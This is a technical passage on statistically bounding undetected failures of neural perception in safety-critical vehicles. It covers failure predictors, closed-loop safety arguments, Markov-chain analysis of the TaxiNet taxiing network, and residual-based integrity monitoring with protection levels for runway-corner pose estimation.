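3. Count the frames with both a failure and no alarm. Also calculate the failure rate and miss rate separately for conditions defined in advance, such as glare or darkness.
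4. Insert artificial failures into randomly chosen frames and measure the miss rate on them. Multiply it by the network's real failure rate and compare the product with the joint rate from step 3.
5. Repeat the test with predictors that each differ from the original in one respect, such as the camera, training data, features or labels. Set all thresholds to the same false alarm rate, and train each version several times, because a single pair of networks may be untypical.

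Step 4 measures the error that multiplying the rates would cause, and step 5 helps to find its source. With the numbers in the earlier example, 10,000 independent frames would contain about 60 failures, 30 of them undetected. The 95% range for the joint rate would be about 0.20% to 0.43%, far above the 0.0095% from multiplying the rates. But 60 failures would probably be too few to show whether a different camera had reduced the miss rate from 50% to 40%.

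Engineers can get more failures by deliberately collecting hard frames, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use. If half of the 10,000 frames were hard, about 2,500 would be failures. This works only for hazards that someone has thought to define.

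## Bounding undetected failures in a closed-loop safety argument

A safety argument for a camera-guided robot can use a failure predictor to cover the moments when the primary network breaks its perception contract. The argument has four premises:

1. The controller keeps the robot safe while perception meets the contract.
2. An alarm leads to a safe fallback in time.
3. Contract violations without an alarm are rarer than a stated bound.
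4. The bound holds in the places and conditions where the robot works.

If all four are true, perception can cause an accident only through an undetected violation, so such accidents are no more frequent than the bound.

### The controller

Engineers prove the controller safe for a model of the robot, but the real robot may behave differently. The braking robot from the earlier example needs 80 cm to stop and brakes at an estimated 1 m, so its contract can allow overestimates of up to 20 cm. If a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance to 95 cm, an overestimate of 15 cm still meets the contract, but the robot hits the obstacle.

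Stopping distance and speed are much easier to measure than a network's accuracy in all kinds of light. Engineers can prove the controller safe for the longest stopping distance they expect and accept a stricter contract. If that distance is 95 cm, the contract would allow an overestimate of only 5 cm.

The proof also does not cover what happens after a violation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that contract-based methods cannot quantify safety when the contract is not met. The proof therefore stops applying after a single bad frame, even if that frame does no harm.

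### Short violations and long runs

Suppose a network violates its contract on 2% of frames, and the predictor misses 5% of those violations. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, including 720 violations, 36 of them undetected. If every undetected violation counted as a possible accident, the bound would be 36 accidents an hour. This calculation is valid only if engineers measured the 5% on this network's own violations, because the network and the predictor tend to fail together.

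A useful proof must therefore tolerate short violations. Engineers can shrink the set of safe states to those from which the robot can act on $k$ wrong estimates in a row and still recover. At 20 m/s, the car in the earlier braking example needs 59 m of clear road to tolerate nine frames without an alarm.

That figure assumes the car holds its speed during the nine frames, but a wrong estimate could make the controller accelerate. At 2 m/s², the car would reach 21.8 m/s and need 67 m.

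The 36 undetected violations would do no harm if they were single frames and the car had time to recover between them, but in runs of ten they could cause about four crashes an hour. Engineers therefore need to bound how often runs of undetected violations last longer than $k$ frames.

### The fallback

The fallback may need the perception that has just failed. A car that pulls over has to find the hard shoulder, and a drone that lands has to find clear ground. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a fallback that does not use the network, such as braking in the lane. But a car behind may then hit the braking car, so the fallback adds a risk of its own:

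$$\text{accidents per hour} \le r + a\,q$$

Here $r$ is the hourly rate of undetected runs that are too long to tolerate, $a$ is the number of fallbacks per hour, and $q$ is the probability that a fallback ends in an accident. If $r$ is 1 in 10,000, $a$ is 10, and $q$ is 1 in 100,000, fallbacks account for half the total risk. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces $r$ but increases $a$, so beyond some point, lowering it further makes the robot less safe.

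The robot must also start the fallback early enough. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) precompute a table of the lowest probability of staying safe over the next few moments for every state and control action. If the robot assigns 90% probability to a state with a table value of 0.999 and 10% to one with a value of 0.6, the weighted average is 0.959. A robot could start its fallback when this average falls below a limit.

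Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the estimates are conservative if the model is conservative and the state estimator is calibrated. They tested the method on simulated water tanks. A robot that is confidently wrong about its position would look up the wrong row of the table, so the method cannot replace an independent check on perception.

### What a test without failures shows

If an undetected long run has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the probability of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

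$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 hours without an undetected long run, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without an undetected long run. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would need about ten years to accumulate those hours, and any change to the network or predictor would restart the count. If one undetected long run occurs in $n$ hours, the upper limit on the hourly rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

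Testing the network and predictor separately saves time only if engineers create violations artificially. Suppose real violations occur once every ten hours, and the predictor catches 300 in a row. Its miss rate is then below 1%, so undetected violations occur less than once every 1,000 hours. But recording 300 real violations takes 3,000 hours of driving, and driving that long without an undetected violation gives the same limit directly. Artificial violations can be collected faster, but they may be easier or harder for the predictor to catch than real ones.

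The trials must be independent, and errors can persist between frames, so a complete journey is a better unit than a frame. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying neural networks by sampling, counts each run as one trial in its analysis of an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off course, and taxis 100 m at 5 m/s with artificial noise in its images. The analysis found that it did not meet the requirement to finish within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% probability.

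### When the rate depends on the state

A network's overall error rate can be low even if it fails often in a dangerous state, so some methods estimate errors separately for each region of the state space. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that brakes when its network detects an obstacle. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates an interval for the detection probability in each. Earlier models used the observed share of detections, which may be higher than the true probability by chance.

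All the intervals have to be right at once. With 100 bins and 95% confidence overall, each bin needs 99.95% confidence, which raises the upper limit on its miss rate after $n$ images without a miss from $3/n$ to $7.6/n$. With 1,000 images per bin, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.76%.

The detection probability also changes within a bin. In a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, it was 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. An interval around the average of roughly 50% would be too optimistic for a car at the far end of this bin. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by how much the curve changes across the bin.

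For a car starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the widened intervals gave a range that contained the true safety probability at every bin width tested. Without widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures the largest change within each bin, which may not be true if detection suddenly gets worse at one distance.

### Whether the bound survives deployment

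A bound from one city or season may not hold in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether the original model still describes the network's errors in a new environment. They first build a model with probability intervals and calculate the lowest safety probability consistent with it, $1-\beta$. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that the network's error rates there lie inside the intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, the robot is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

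Suppose the network located the robot correctly in 900 of 1,000 training images for one state, which gives an interval from about 88% to 92%. If it is correct in 850 of 1,000 images from the new environment, the confidence that the old interval still applies is well below 1%. If it is correct in 90 of 100, the confidence is about 50%, even though the observed rate is still 90%. A small sample can therefore lower the confidence even when the environments are the same.

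Peper and colleagues combine the states' confidences by taking the median, because states with little data make the minimum very low. Up to half the states can fall below the median, and these may include the dangerous ones. Even the minimum overstates confidence in the whole system. If 100 states each conform with 99% probability and the data for each are independent, the probability that all of them conform is only 37%.

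The method needs the robot's true state in the new environment, so engineers have to run a trial there and measure that state before deployment. The method cannot warn about later changes, such as the first snow. To handle those, the operator has to restrict the robot to tested conditions and keep counting undetected violations during use.

### A taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain

Instead of treating every contract violation as a possible accident, engineers can calculate how errors combine over time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centreline and its heading. They modelled the system as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one:

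1. Divide the distance from the centreline into five bands and the heading into left, straight and right.
2. Run the network on 11,108 images with known positions and count its estimates for each true band. This table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, for example, the network classified 67.5% as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right.
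4. Combine these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion.
5. Use a model checker, a program that adds up the probabilities of all possible paths, to calculate the chance of reaching an error. An error means being more than 8 m from the centreline or turned more than 35 degrees.

The system also checks each image at run time. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of images to find activation patterns that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

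The check accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuilt the confusion matrices from the accepted images alone, since the controller now acts only on those. For an aircraft that starts straight on the centreline, the published transition probabilities give these results:

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong heading band, share of images used | 30.0% | 24.0% |
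| Turned more than 35 degrees within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

The two-move error usually starts when the network makes a mistake that causes the controller to turn right, which has a probability of 26.6%. With the aircraft now pointing right, the network makes another mistake and the controller turns right again, which has a probability of 3.7%. The probability of both mistakes is the product, 0.98%. The check lowers the two individual probabilities to 23.7% and 1.8%.

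The check is a weak failure predictor. It missed 66% of the heading errors and rejected 11% of the images with a correct heading. It still more than halved the risk, partly because it caught 135 of the 211 images in which the network mistook a right heading for a left one. That mistake makes the controller turn further in the wrong direction. A miss rate averaged over all errors would not show this benefit.

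### What the chain assumes

The model draws an independent error at each move, but a shadow that causes the network to make one error will probably cause it to make another. When the aircraft leaves the taxiway in three moves, it usually turns right and then drives straight twice because of two further errors. If the first of these two errors always led to the second, the probability of leaving the taxiway without the check would rise from 0.91% to about 5.3%.

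The abort probability also depends on the assumption that images fail the check independently. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated abort probabilities on the order of one in a million. For each decision, the chance of ten independent rejections in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about one in 30 million. If the sun shines into the camera, all ten images may fail together, and the system would abort far more often.

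The modelled aircraft also stays still while the system takes new images. At 5 m/s and ten frames a second, a real aircraft would travel 5 m while taking ten images. The model would have to move the aircraft after every rejected image to check whether the fallback comes in time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. The intervals were narrower with the check, but the calculation could cover only a few moves within its two-hour limit. All the results assume that the mix of images in use matches the mix in the test set.

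### Bright and dark taxiways

In the 2025 extension, Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images by lighting instead of using a run-time check. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The researchers built a confusion matrix for each condition and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft started straight on the centreline with a probability of at least 90%, and the results are for the worst starting positions this allows.

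| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses all the images together, as the 2023 analysis did. An airport that relied on it would overestimate the risk in bright light tenfold and underestimate the risk in the dark by almost half. Separate models partly answer the objection that a bound may not hold in deployment, because the operator can restrict the system to bright light. The aircraft then needs a reliable way to detect changes in the light.

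Operators often cannot predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a limit on the aircraft's possible starting positions that still holds at the end of each period, whatever the lighting. If the probability of an error in one period is then at most $\epsilon$, the probability over $k$ periods is at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they proved this with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives an upper bound on the risk of 52% for two periods and 97% for ten. In bright light alone, a stricter limit on the starting positions allowed $\epsilon = 0.01$, which lowers the bound for ten periods to 9.6%. The true risk may be well below these bounds. Watson and colleagues also warn against taking the probabilities literally, because the model is so coarse.

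Engineers could combine the two studies by rebuilding the matrices separately for each lighting condition, using only accepted images. This would show whether the run-time check still helps in the dark, where the aircraft needs it most.

### A residual test for runway corners

Landing systems can use geometry to check a network's output. Valentin and colleagues did this for a system that calculates an aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from four runway corners. They adapted a test from satellite navigation, where receivers use extra satellites to detect a faulty signal. The system uses the calculated pose to project the real corners into the image, then measures the differences, called residuals, between these projections and the corners the network found.

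With each pixel error divided by its predicted standard deviation, the measurements and residuals are

$$z = H\beta + v + f, \qquad r = (I - HH^{\dagger})(v+f)$$

The vector $z$ holds the deviations of the eight corner coordinates, and $\beta$ is the change in pose that the solver estimates from them. The matrix $H$ describes how the corners move in the image when the pose changes, $v$ is ordinary noise, and $f$ is a fault, such as a misidentified corner. Multiplying $z$ by $I - HH^{\dagger}$ removes any deviation that a change in pose could cause.

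If there is no fault and the predicted variances are right, the squared length of $r$ follows a chi-squared distribution. It has two degrees of freedom, because the solver uses eight coordinates to find six unknowns. The system raises an alarm when the length of $r$ exceeds 4.8, which limits false alarms to 1 in 100,000.

The test caught the earlier case in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When Valentin and colleagues introduced an error of the same size into all their test images, the residuals were also clearly larger than normal. The published pseudocode for the test reverses the final accept and reject decisions.

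### Errors without a residual

The test cannot detect a fault that moves the corners exactly as a real change of pose would. If the network places all four corners where they would appear from 50 m closer, they fit that wrong position perfectly, and the residual is zero. Six of the eight independent directions in which the coordinates can move correspond to changes in pose, so an error leaves a residual only if it has a component in the other two.

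No finite error bound is possible without an assumption about faults. Suppose a robot averages the readings of two rangefinders that measure the same distance, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 5 m. If both can be wrong by the same amount, the error in the average can be arbitrarily large without raising the alarm. If at most one can be wrong, any fault larger than 5 m raises the alarm, so an undetected fault changes the average by at most 2.5 m, apart from small effects of noise.

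Bruvik and colleagues therefore define fault hypotheses, each specifying which corners may be wrong. The remaining corners must still determine the pose, which takes at least three, so a system with four corners can allow for only one fault at a time.

### Protection levels and alert limits

A protection level is a bound on the error in one component of the pose that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has passed the residual test. For component $j$, Bruvik and colleagues calculate it as

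$$\mathrm{PL}_j = g_j\,\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

The first term covers an undetected fault. For each corner, the method finds the direction of error that changes the pose most for a given residual, and $g_j$ is the largest ratio of pose change to residual across the corners. $\lambda$ is the size of the residual at which a fault still has a small, specified chance of passing the test. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation calculated from the keypoint variances.

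The permitted risk determines $\lambda$ and $k$. In the published example, the total risk is 1 in 100,000, divided equally between noise and faults. The example assumes a fault probability of 1 in 10,000 per corner, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. To keep undetected faults within 5 in a million, the test can miss at most 1.25% of faults. This gives a $\lambda$ of about 7.0, and the noise limit gives a $k$ of about 4.6.

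An aircraft compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. It uses the position estimated from the camera while the protection level is below the alert limit and switches to other instruments when the protection level exceeds it. The alert limit acts like a perception contract that the system can check in flight, because the system can compute the protection level without knowing the true position.

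Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with image errors that had a standard deviation of one pixel in each coordinate. At 2 km, the protection level along the runway was more than 700 m, and the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m. A sideways alert limit of 10 m would therefore make the camera unavailable at that distance.

Adding keypoints narrows the bounds. At 1 km, the bound along the runway fell from more than 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and less than 26 m with 30. The extra points lie along the runway's edges, so the network would have to find them reliably.

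Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument also lowers the protection levels, because the camera then has to determine only three unknowns. At 2 km, the levels fell to less than 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. This calculation treats the orientation as exact, but a heading error of 0.1 degrees at that distance can move the calculated position sideways by about 3.5 m, which is more than the sideways protection level.

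### Faults outside the hypotheses

The assumed fault rate matters more than is apparent from the formula. With four corners, the method cannot bound the effect of two faults in the same image, so it subtracts the probability of two or more faults from the permitted risk. If faults are independent and occur at each corner in 1 of every 10,000 images, two or more coincide in only 6 of every 100 million images. But if each corner is wrong in more than about 13 of every 10,000 images, the probability of multiple faults exceeds the permitted risk, and the protection level is infinite again.

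Faults are unlikely to be independent. A network that mistakes something else for the far end of the runway misplaces two corners at once, as in the 184 m example. If one fault in ten also affected a second corner, double faults would occur in 4 images in 100,000, four times the permitted total. The residual test may still catch many of them, but the protection level does not guarantee that it will.

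The predicted variances have to be accurate too. Without the 20% increase that Valentin and colleagues suggested for their network's standard deviations, the noise margin of 4.6 standard deviations would really be only 3.8, and noise would exceed it about 29 times as often as intended.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 also applies to one image and one pose component. A one-minute approach may contain about 60 independent errors, if each lasts roughly a second. The risk for one component could then reach 0.06% over the approach, so designers have to set a stricter limit per image.

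Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to measure the fault rate. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 for one corner takes 30,000 independent images without a fault there. Showing that double faults are rarer than the total permitted risk takes 300,000 images without a double fault. Valentin and colleagues had 1,261 test images. Even if a corner had been right in all of them, its fault rate could be as high as 0.24%, and the four-corner method gives no finite bound at that rate.
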